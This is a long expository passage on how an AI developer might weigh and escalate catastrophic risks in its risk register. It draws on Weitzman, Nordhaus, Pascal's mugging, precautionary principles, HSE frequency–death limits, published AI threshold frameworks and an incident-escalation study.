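Ten halvings would leave people with a thousandth of what they have now, and they would starve before that. Weitzman therefore sets a floor, a level of consumption at which civilisation ends, and derives it from how much extra consumption people would want in return for accepting a small risk of reaching it. This makes the answer finite, but dependent on how much people would want, which nobody knows. If they would want 1% more consumption in return for a 1 in 100,000 chance of the catastrophe, Weitzman calculates that they should give up about 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of it. If they would want only 0.1% more, the same formula gives about 33%.

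Weitzman concludes that the vaguer a tiny probability of disaster is, the more seriously people should take it. The pandemic in the example register is a simple case, since doubt about the best estimate raised its expected loss a hundredfold. Weitzman also lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible catastrophes, but considers climate change more worrying than any of them. Astronomers know the orbits of asteroids and the record of past collisions, so the small probability of an impact is fairly well established. The probability of an AI disaster is much vaguer, which makes AI more like climate change than asteroids in this respect.

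### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepts that the tail can matter greatly but thinks the theorem's assumptions are very strong. If an extra unit of consumption could become infinitely valuable, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small its chance of hitting the Earth, but real societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinous.

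The tail also has to be fat enough. Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and calculated that η would have to be about 4 for a tail this fat to cause the problem, which is higher than economists normally observe. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the tail was fatter among the very worst falls and the data don't include a collapse of civilisation, although the data at the tail's far end all come from Liberia.

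Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about the climate figures. Weitzman used 22 studies to estimate a 5% chance of more than 10 °C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C, and admitted that these numbers were very crude. Nordhaus objected that Weitzman had averaged the studies' extreme values and should have combined the studies first. He also used 400,000 years of data from an Antarctic ice core to argue for an upper limit of about 12 °C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide. Nobody has a comparable record for setting an upper limit on the harm from AI.

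For a company, the reply's most useful point may be that the theorem does not model any policies. However large a hazard's expected loss, the company should still spend its money on measures that would reduce it.

Nordhaus also describes a way to check whether the tail dominates a decision. Planners who prepare for the worst earthquake in 100 years might keep buildings 100 metres from a fault. They then repeat the analysis for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, in 10,000 years and so on. They can stop if the distance levels off, but if it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best distance.

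The pandemic passes this check only because its severity stops at $10 trillion. If the assessors added an outcome 1,000 times as bad and 100 times less likely, the expected loss would be 11 times as high. Adding another outcome, scaled from that one in the same way, would make the expected loss 111 times the original. The board would then base its decision on outcomes that nobody had studied.

Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. The two economists are fairly close on the basic ideas, since both think analysts shouldn't cut off the tail without checking whether doing so changes the decision.

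### Pascal's mugging

Weitzman's argument at least begins with evidence about the climate. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes how a stranger could exploit someone who maximizes expected value without offering any evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the name.

A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal replies that the more the mugger promises, the less he believes it. The mugger then claims to have magical powers, which would make any promise easy to keep. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. At those odds, the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

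When severity has no upper limit, a ranking by expected loss can put an extremely improbable threat at the top if the claimed harm is large enough. A severity-first rule is even more vulnerable to this problem, since a letter threatening to destroy the world by magic could go straight to the board.

The mugging isn't a good reason to ignore the engineered pandemic, however. The pandemic's averaged probability of 1 in 100,000 is 100 billion times the probability that Pascal gives the mugger, and even the assessors' best estimate is a billion times the mugger's probability. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a harder case, in which the mugger wants only a pint of beer and doesn't claim magical powers. He relies on the realistic, though infinitesimal, chance that an everyday action will affect the long-term future of humanity. Someone could use the same argument to make almost any decision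 look like a matter of survival.

### Fanaticism and the alternatives

Philosophers use *fanaticism* for the view that any probability, however small, can outweigh a guaranteed benefit if the stakes are high enough. Most people find this hard to accept, but the alternatives have drawbacks too.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%. He then keeps offering new trades, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1%. Every trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

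It is reckless to think the person should make all the trades, and timid to think they should stop at some point, because stopping means refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last isn't better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the same problem arises with bad outcomes, where they find timidity especially hard to defend.

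A developer would be timid if it capped how much any one harm could count. Suppose it treated every loss above $1 trillion as a loss of $1 trillion. The pandemic's expected loss would fall from $101 million to about $10 million, roughly the same as the fraud campaign's. The developer would also see no benefit in a safeguard that reduced the pandemic's damage from $10 trillion to $1 trillion.

It could instead ignore every probability below some limit. This would deal with the mugger, but most real decisions involve a small change in a probability that is itself fairly large. A safeguard might reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1.999%, and neither figure is small enough to ignore.

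Ignoring small changes as well causes a worse problem, because a company could keep paying for "improvements" that never make it safer. Suppose it faces 1,000 equally likely futures, with damage of $1 million in the first, $2 million in the second and so on up to $1,000 million in the last. It can let the damage in the first future rise to $1,000 million in exchange for reducing the damage in each of the other 999 by $1 million. A company that ignores 1-in-1,000 changes would accept this trade. But the possible damage would still run from $1 million to $1,000 million, with each amount equally likely, so the company would face the same risk as before and could be offered the same trade again.

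Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) adds that people who reject fanaticism must let their rankings depend on remote events their choices don't affect, even those in ancient Egypt. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some of these objections apply only to the less plausible moderate views, and that fanatics face the others too. Barrett compares the situation to classical mechanics, which works well for ordinary objects but fails at extreme speeds.

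Tarsney (2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. If that is right, two sensible boards could give different weights to a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic, but neither could justify ignoring every small probability.

### Maximin and precaution

People who think expected loss gives catastrophes too little weight often appeal to precaution. The simplest precautionary rule is *maximin*: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Without restrictions, this rule is far too strict, because it would require accepting a certain loss of $9.9 trillion to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 trillion.

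In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin only under certain conditions, three of which came from John Rawls's theory of justice. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and the options it rejects must have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner also required the threats to be realistic.

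The pandemic is clearly an unacceptable outcome, and estimates of its probability are arguably unreliable enough for maximin to apply. The condition that people care little about the gains they give up is harder to meet. If holding back a model also means losing a new medicine, patients will care a great deal about that loss. Maximin works better when the safe option is nearly as good as the risky one, for instance if the developer could remove the model's knowledge of dangerous viruses and keep almost everything else.

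Requiring realistic threats excludes the mugger. Hopster notes that scholars of precaution all seem to agree on this requirement. But deciding which threats are realistic requires judging how likely they are, even if nobody has to give a number. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's version captures people's intuitions about precaution and argues that a handful of practices from navigation do so better.

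A milder approach gives the worst outcomes more weight without ignoring the others. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for doing this. One is ambiguity aversion, the idea that people who can't assign a precise probability should decide as if the probability were unfavourable. An ambiguity-averse board might treat the pandemic's probability as 1 in 1,000, which gives an expected loss of $10 billion. The other reason is risk avoidance, which gives bad outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. If a review established that the probability was 1 in 10 million, the ambiguity-averse board would no longer have a reason for extra caution, but a risk-avoiding board still would. Buchak considers risk avoidance the better foundation for precaution.

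In the mid-2000s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, proposed a narrower version of it for catastrophic harm. He argued that regulators should take special measures against a risk with a catastrophic worst case, even if they can't judge its probability reliably. The mildest form only requires them to count the whole expected loss, including the panic and disruption that would follow a disaster. A stronger form adds a margin of safety, much as households pay an insurer more than their average losses. Under this form, the developer might reasonably spend $150 million to remove an expected loss of $101 million. It wouldn't have to spend an unlimited amount, because regulators would also consider the cost of precautions.

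### Choices that nobody can undo

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave another reason for caution in 1974, and it applies even to people who care only about expected value. They were writing about developing natural land, which can't be restored once someone builds on it but can still be built on later if they wait. If more information about the consequences is coming, building now has the further disadvantage of losing the chance to use it.

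Suppose an AI company could earn $100 million by publishing a model's weights, which it could never take back. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and would cause $800 million of harm. Publishing now is worth $20 million on average, which is the $100 million in earnings minus an expected $80 million in harm. The company could instead wait a year while researchers find out whether the model is dangerous. It would then publish only if the model were safe, and would earn $90 million because of the delay. Since there is a 90% chance that the model is safe, waiting is worth $81 million on average.

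If nobody studied the model during that year, waiting would be worth only $10 million, and the company would do better to publish immediately. The argument is also weaker for a model that stays on the company's own servers, because the company can withdraw it if researchers find a problem.

Precautions can be irreversible too. Weitzman points out that societies can't easily remove the greenhouse gases they have emitted, but they also can't recover money spent on clean technology that turns out to be unnecessary. Societies may also learn too late how severe the effects of emissions are, because the climate takes centuries to respond fully.

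### Small risks that add up

A risk can look negligible because people consider only one decision at a time. If each release of a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 50 releases is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Everyone who approved a release could truthfully say it was 99.9% likely to be safe. But if 12 developers each made 50 such releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 45%. In the devil's trades, losses of only 0.1% each compound in the same way.

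This calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If they all depend on a single flaw that either causes a catastrophe at the first release or never does, the total stays near 0.1%. If each model is more dangerous than the last, the total is higher than 4.9%.

A manager who approves one release can't see the total risk across releases, but a board that receives every potentially catastrophic case can. This is a reason to escalate such cases even if severe harms get no special weight. The board could set a limit for the whole series and divide it among the releases. For example, if it divided a 1% limit equally among 50 releases, each would have to stay below about 0.02%.

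### The limits of strict priority

These arguments support giving catastrophes more weight, or at least more attention, but not *strict priority*, under which any reduction in a catastrophic risk comes before preventing any lesser harm.

Strict priority gives no basis for choosing between two equally severe catastrophes. If the developer could prevent only one of two $10 trillion disasters, a board that looked only at severity would have no reason to prevent the likelier one, even if it were 100 times as likely as the other.

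Strict priority also leads back to fanaticism, because it sets no limit on what the developer must spend to prevent the pandemic. Lowering the pandemic's probability by one in a trillion reduces its expected loss by $10, but the developer would have to pay for every such reduction before it spent anything on fraud or privacy.

Precautions can also carry catastrophic risks. Weitzman raises this problem for nuclear power, geoengineering and storing carbon in the ocean floor, which could limit warming but might have fat tails too. With AI, suppose that holding back a model removes a 1 in 100,000 chance that it helps cause a pandemic, but that the model would have sped up vaccine research enough to reduce the chance of an equally severe natural pandemic from 1% to 0.99%. The lost benefit is ten times as large as the risk removed, so holding back the model makes a pandemic more likely. Sunstein's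 main objection to the usual precautionary principle is that it would forbid both options in a case like this.

Opponents of regulation could abuse this argument by inventing a disaster for every safety measure. The requirement that a threat be realistic should therefore also apply to the dangers of precautions.

### What a review is worth

Expected value can itself justify sending the pandemic to the board. Suppose that a mitigation would cost $50 million and remove 90% of the risk, and that a review could reveal the true probability before the developer decides whether to buy it. The table gives the harm prevented minus the cost of the mitigation, in millions of dollars, before the cost of the review:

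| Choice | If the probability is 1 in 10 million (99% belief) | If it is 1 in 1,000 (1% belief) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the mitigation without a review | −49.1 | 8,950 | 40.9 |
| Review first, then buy it only if it is worth the cost | 0 | 8,950 | 89.5 |

The review is worth the difference between the two averages, about $48.6 million. All of this value comes from the 99% chance that the developer finds out it doesn't need the mitigation. If the mitigation cost $200 million, the developer wouldn't buy it without a review, because it prevents only $91 million of harm on average. With a review, the developer would buy it in the 1% of cases in which the danger is high, and the review would be worth $88 million.

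Real reviews are less reliable than a perfect one. If this review missed the higher probability 10% of the time, it would be worth about $39.7 million with the $50 million mitigation. If it missed the higher probability more than about 54% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the developer should buy the mitigation whatever the review found. Delay also reduces the review's value. If the model stayed in use without the mitigation during a perfect six-month review, the review would be worth only about $3.6 million. The board could avoid some of this loss by ordering temporary safeguards.

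This calculation also requires someone to write down the 1% first. Assessors who recorded only their best estimate would conclude that the review was worthless, because they would think there was nothing left to learn. Under a severity floor, the board reviews the pandemic risk anyway. This can be worthwhile even if there is only a remote chance that the estimate is seriously wrong. For example, a $100,000 review that reveals the true probability pays for itself if there is at least a 1 in 90,000 chance that this probability is 1 in 1,000. The board still can't study every risk without being overloaded.

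This supports studying the pandemic risk but not, by itself, forbidding the model. A review is useful because its result can change the decision, and it leaves the developer free to release the model afterwards. A ban gives up the model's benefits in every case, including the 99% in which the risk is tiny, and the calculation so far omits those benefits.

With the mitigation, the model's expected cost is about $60 million a year, with $50 million for the mitigation and $10 million for the remaining risk. On these figures, banning it without a review makes sense only if its benefits are worth less than $60 million a year. Giving the pandemic three times its normal weight would raise that threshold only to about $80 million.

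Suppose the model is worth $500 million a year. If the review finds a probability of 1 in 10 million, the developer should release it. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would still be $1 billion with the mitigation in place, and the developer should hold the model back.

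## Combining the three rules in one risk register

A developer can't do a calculation like the one for the pandemic, which accounts for review, mitigation and benefits, for every entry on its risk register. It needs a routine that sends the few potentially catastrophic entries to people who will do such a calculation, and handles the rest with little effort. The developer can base this routine partly on methods researchers have proposed for linking risk estimates, safeguards and capability tests.

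### Deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that a company first set a risk threshold, the amount of risk it is willing to accept, such as a maximum yearly chance of a certain number of deaths. The company then models how an AI model's abilities could lead to that harm, and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability beyond which the risk would exceed the risk threshold. From then on it relies mainly on capability tests, because they are much more reliable than risk estimates.

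This would answer Ziosi and colleagues' complaint that capability thresholds aren't tied to a concrete accident or its probability. It would also let a company measure different dangers in the same units, so that it didn't accidentally set a strict threshold for weapons and a lax one for cyberattacks. And a company that has chosen its limit in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

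The main weakness of risk thresholds is that the risk estimates are poor. A company that knows the threshold also has a reason to estimate a risk just below it. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people to estimate different steps of an attack, so that nobody controls the total estimate. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. For example, crossing one could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, which might have a veto. This is a form of escalation, but it depends on the estimated risk, not on severity alone.

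Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a project of the OECD and Oxford researchers among others, asked 166 experts about ideas like these in autumn 2024. The experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before release | 1.49 |
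| Companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk is a problem | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Companies should use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |

The average response was exactly zero, or neutral, on whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on release. The experts therefore liked risk thresholds as a prompt for scrutiny but were lukewarm about deriving capability thresholds from them. People in the private sector were neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others mildly supported it (0.70). Company staff may know better how hard the derivation is, but their employers also benefit from flexibility. Schuett also helped write the 2024 proposal, and the survey included no direct question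 about whether thresholds are a good idea.

### Pairing warning signs with safeguards

A capability threshold also needs a standard for the safeguards it triggers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting the two together. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking test must have a specified level of security, to keep the chance of causing $500 million of damage below 1% a year.

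The tolerated risk, the level of danger and the quality of the safeguards are linked, so a company that sets any two also sets the third. Suppose the developer in the example register tolerates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic each year, and its model has the dangerous capability. On the earlier figures, its safeguards can fail no more than about 0.15% of the time. If the best available safeguards fail 1% of the time, the developer has to hold the model back or admit that it is accepting a risk of about 1 in 15,000 a year.

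Campos and colleagues would pause development in that situation. They would also record each pair of indicators in the risk register, along with the risk before and after safeguards, a named owner and a dated plan. They acknowledge that nobody can yet link test scores to risks very precisely.

Some harms may be too hard to quantify. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on an expert meeting in Oxford about sorting AI systems into levels of risk with set responses. It recommends numerical estimates where the data allow them, as they may for cyberattacks. Otherwise, a company would describe a set of harmful scenarios. It would put a system in the highest tier if one of the scenarios could fully happen, or in a lower tier if only parts of one could. It would use capabilities alone only if scenarios didn't work either.

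This is sensible, but it makes the tiers hard to compare. Nobody could say whether a half-realised scenario of losing control of an AI system is worse than a 1% chance of a $500 million cyberattack. Caputo and colleagues partly allow for such uncertainty with safety margins, which are wider where measurement is poor or the possible harm is severe. They would also repeat the assessment before, during and after training, and again after release if something important changed, such as someone discovering a new way to get past a model's refusals.

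### How a frequency–death curve sets a limit

None of these proposals gives a figure for how much risk is too much. Regulators of dangerous industries often set one with an F–N (frequency–death) curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents kill N or more people. Analysts plot a curve for each site, and the regulator draws a line that the curve shouldn't cross. The line slopes downwards, so the more people an accident would kill, the less likely it must be.

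Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set one point on such a line in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001. HSE considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency at a major industrial site is above 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE still presents the document as its inspectors' approach to evaluating risks.

The figure comes from a decision about Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the danger that industrial plants posed to residents, and ministers decided that the risk, after some improvements, was just tolerable.

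HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a guide to assessing chemical sites that the regulator has since withdrawn, extended this point into a line. Each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, the permitted frequency falls tenfold:

limit = 1/5,000 × 50/N = 1/(100 × N)

The guide put a second line a hundred times lower, below which a risk is broadly acceptable. Extending both lines to a million deaths, far beyond any accident at a chemical plant, gives these limits:

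| Deaths | Intolerable above (per year) | Broadly acceptable below (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |

Between the two lines, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. The guide mentions a suggestion that, near the upper line, this could mean spending up to ten times what the benefit is worth.

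The upper line itself gives no extra weight to catastrophes. It allows accidents that kill exactly N people to cause an average of one death per century, whatever N is, so it limits expected deaths. A steeper line would limit large accidents more strictly. If the permitted frequency fell a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, the limit for a million deaths would be 1 in 2 trillion. However, the guide notes that research had questioned adding an explicit penalty for scale.

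If the pandemic in the example register would kill a million people, even the best estimate of its probability, 1 in 10 million, is ten times the limit, and the averaged probability is about a thousand times it. The risk would therefore be intolerable whichever figure is right.

The line may be the wrong one for AI. HSE warns that its criterion may not suit even a burst dam. At $10 million per death, one death per century is an expected loss of $100,000 a year, a very low limit for a technology that a billion people use. Koessler and colleagues would allow a higher limit for an activity with greater benefits. They also cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly frequency for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry, so a company could probably find a precedent for whatever limit it preferred. Koessler and colleagues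 think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose a limit.

Even in Britain, exceeding the limit mostly leads to further questions. In the late 2000s, about 50 of some 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded it, and the withdrawn guide recommended voluntary improvements where the only problem was the risk of a large accident.

### A combined rule

The following rule is this reference's own synthesis of ideas from Koessler, Campos, Caputo and their colleagues, none of whom has proposed it in this form.

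1. *Escalation*: a hazard goes to a named senior body if its worst credible harm could exceed the severity floor, assuming the safeguards fail, and someone has written down how the model could lead to that harm. Only that body may accept the risk.
2. *Likelihood*: staff record a range, the evidence for each end of it, and how strongly they believe each figure.
3. *Capability test*: every escalated entry has a test, and staff choose in advance which results will force a reassessment.
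4. *Order*: the senior body ranks its entries by how much harm a given amount of money or staff time would prevent. Managers rank all the other entries by expected loss.
5. *Closure*: nobody may close an escalated entry on the strength of a low point estimate alone.

The written path keeps out threats like Pascal's mugger without requiring a probability. A page is enough, as long as each step could realistically happen.

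The register needs to name the senior body because responsibility is often vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve AI company frameworks they studied left it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk management was zero. Campos and colleagues recommend having such an executive, who would challenge the managers responsible for particular risks but not make decisions for them.

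An inconclusive capability test should force a reassessment too, as it did with OpenAI's Astra.

The two lists use different orders because estimating what a safeguard would achieve takes work. A company can do that work for 20 catastrophic hazards but probably not for 400 ordinary ones. Expected loss is a reasonable substitute for the ordinary ones if managers calculate it from actual figures, since scores on a risk matrix can rank a smaller expected loss above a larger one.

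Closing an entry differs from accepting it, because staff keep testing for an accepted risk. The senior body could close an entry if the company withdrew the model, if two independent arguments showed that the harm couldn't happen, or if even the top of the likelihood range fell below a limit set in advance. That limit could come from a risk threshold like HSE's, preferably one chosen by a regulator.

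### The four entries under the combined rule

Suppose the developer keeps its severity floor of $1 billion and names its board's risk committee as the senior body. The grid attack and the pandemic go to the committee, with these details:

| Entry | Range of yearly likelihood | Evidence | Result that forces a reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| C. Grid cyberattack | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 80 | A model of the attack. The lower figure assumes that success at one step doesn't make the next more likely | The AI model breaks into a replica of a utility's network, or testers can't rule out that it could |
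| D. Engineered pandemic | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 | Judgement only | Novices do clearly better at a related laboratory task with the AI model's help, or the study is inconclusive |

The original register had a single probability for the grid attack. If staff give 90% weight to a probability of 1 in 1,000 and 10% to 1 in 80, the average is about 1 in 460, and the expected loss rises from $5 million to about $11 million. The pandemic's averaged expected loss is still $101 million.

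The committee then considers possible mitigations. A $50 million mitigation would remove 90% of the pandemic risk, preventing about $91 million of harm on average, or $1.80 per dollar spent. Suppose a $5 million intrusion-detection programme would halve the risk of a grid attack. It would prevent about $5.5 million of harm, or $1.10 per dollar.

| List | Entry | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Committee, 1st | D. Engineered pandemic | Order a quick review and temporary safeguards, then buy the mitigation unless the review finds that the risk is low |
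| Committee, 2nd | C. Grid cyberattack | Pay for the detection programme and find out whether the steps are independent |
| Managers, 1st | B. Fraud campaign (expected loss $10 million) | Fund the measures that prevent the most fraud per dollar |
| Managers, 2nd | A. Privacy leaks (expected loss $1.8 million) | Make cheap fixes and track the total cost |

The grid attack would move ahead of the pandemic if its detection programme cost $2 million instead of $5 million, because the programme would then prevent about $2.70 of harm per dollar. The grid attack's expected loss would still be only about a ninth of the pandemic's.

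The committee's entries also don't automatically get the money. If managers could halve the fraud risk for $1 million, they would prevent $5 million of harm, which would be a better use of the first $1 million than either of the committee's measures.

If the laboratory study shows that the model has the dangerous capability, the pandemic's expected loss rises to $6.8 billion, and the mitigation would prevent about $6.1 billion of harm. That still leaves an expected loss of about $680 million a year, so the committee has to consider holding the model back.

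If the study finds no sign of the capability but would miss it a fifth of the time when it is present, the expected loss falls to about $20 million. The mitigation would then prevent only $18 million of harm for $50 million, and the committee could reasonably decide not to buy it. But the entry stays open, and staff repeat the test on the next model.

### How an auditor would test it

A company could formally follow this rule and still keep catastrophic risks from reaching the committee, so someone independent has to check. Campos and colleagues recommend internal auditors who report to the board's audit committee, and outside specialists for technical questions. Seven of the twelve AI company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit.

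An auditor could start with a random sample of entries that staff had downgraded or closed, and ask what new evidence justified each change. If one in ten changes was unjustified, a sample of 30 from a long list would include at least one about 96% of the time. A failed attempt to reproduce the attack might justify a change, but a lower estimate from the same people with no new evidence would not.

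The auditor could then vary each probability within its recorded range and see what changes:

| Measure | Harm prevented per dollar, lowest likelihood | Harm prevented per dollar, highest likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic mitigation, $50 million | $0.02 | $180 |
| Grid detection programme, $5 million | $0.50 | $6.40 |

Either measure could rank first, and each could be good value or a waste of money, so the committee should treat its order as provisional and pay for better evidence where it can. Both entries stay with the committee throughout, because escalation depends only on severity. The auditor should object if the committee accepts a risk that looks tolerable only at the low end of its range.

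Varying the figures doesn't help if the range is too narrow, so the auditor should also ask outside experts for their own ranges without showing them the company's.

Staff may also adjust severities to avoid the committee. Suppose 14 entries have severities between $800 million and $1 billion, and two between $1 billion and $1.25 billion. If an entry were equally likely to fall in either band, 14 or more of the 16 would fall in the lower one about once in 480 times. Larger harms tend to be rarer, so some imbalance is normal, but an imbalance this large would justify having someone else rate all 16. The auditor should also look for large hazards that staff have split into several small ones.

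The last check is how many entries the committee receives, how long it spends on each, and how often it changes what staff propose. If it never changes a proposal, the proposals may be excellent, or the committee may not be reading them. If it receives no entries all year, the floor is probably too high or staff aren't reporting hazards.

### Comparison with rules for AI incidents

An auditor can also test a rule on past incidents to see which ones it would have caught. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* with their own criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Their eight criteria include whether AI helped cause the incident, how severe the harm is, whether it is reversible, and whether the incident was a near miss that revealed a wider problem. Some events trigger escalation even without confirmed harm, including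 help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights and loss of control by the developer.

Of ten incidents tested against the criteria, five qualified for escalation, two qualified for a milder alert and three warranted no international response. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-backed spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. Gradual harm was harder to assess. For example, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but together they might rate 4 or 5. The criteria caught this case because they group incidents that have the same root cause. California's law, which refers to a "single incident", has no such provision.

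The combined rule's severity floor should likewise apply to the total harm from a shared cause over a stated period. Otherwise, a flaw that leaked millions of people's records in thousands of small incidents might never reach the committee.

Some harms have no clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule based on events would trigger escalation either permanently or never. They suggest monitoring such harms as banks monitor fraud, by setting a tolerance and escalating when losses exceed it. The developer could do this for privacy leaks, for instance by telling the committee if the yearly cost doubled. But it would first need a reliable baseline, which nobody has for most psychological harms.

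The criteria also excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. The combined rule is more cautious because it only requires staff to explain how a model could realistically contribute to a harm, not to prove that one did. That suits a register of future risks, although the committee will receive more entries about risks that never materialize.

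These tests show where problems with escalation criteria arise, but not how often. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents themselves and note that other assessors might have judged some of them differently.

### What the rule costs and where it can fail

The combined rule takes more work than any of the three alone. Staff have to write causal paths, justify ranges and run tests, and a realistic laboratory study can be slow and expensive. The committee has to learn enough about viruses and power grids to ask useful questions. Some releases will be late because of suspected hazards that turn out to be harmless.

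Written paths to catastrophe are also dangerous if stolen. A thief would learn more from a good account of how a model could help cause a pandemic than from a line in a spreadsheet, so the company has to limit who can read it. Lawyers may also object, because a detailed register could show a court that the company knew about a risk and accepted it. If staff respond by writing vaguely, the rule loses much of its value.

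The severity-first rule can't escalate a hazard that nobody has thought of. Campos and colleagues recommend letting testers, including outsiders, look for dangers without a predefined list, and starting a fuller analysis when they find a severe one. This should help, but the register will always be incomplete.

The decision still depends on the probability estimates. If someone lowered the confidence in the higher estimate of the pandemic's probability from 1% to 0.1%, the harm prevented per dollar would fall from $1.80 to about $0.20, and the mitigation would no longer look worth buying. The pandemic would stay on the committee's list, so members could challenge the change, but they might have no better figure to offer.

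The committee may also make bad decisions. Its members work for or oversee a company that profits from releasing models, and the rule lets them accept any risk. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, two of the statements with the strongest agreement were that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). A limit set by a regulator would constrain the committee more than any limit the company set for itself.

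No single company's register can show the total risk to the public. If 12 developers each accepted an independent 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing a pandemic, the combined yearly chance would be about 1 in 8,000, even if every committee had followed the rule. Only someone who had seen all 12 registers could calculate that total.
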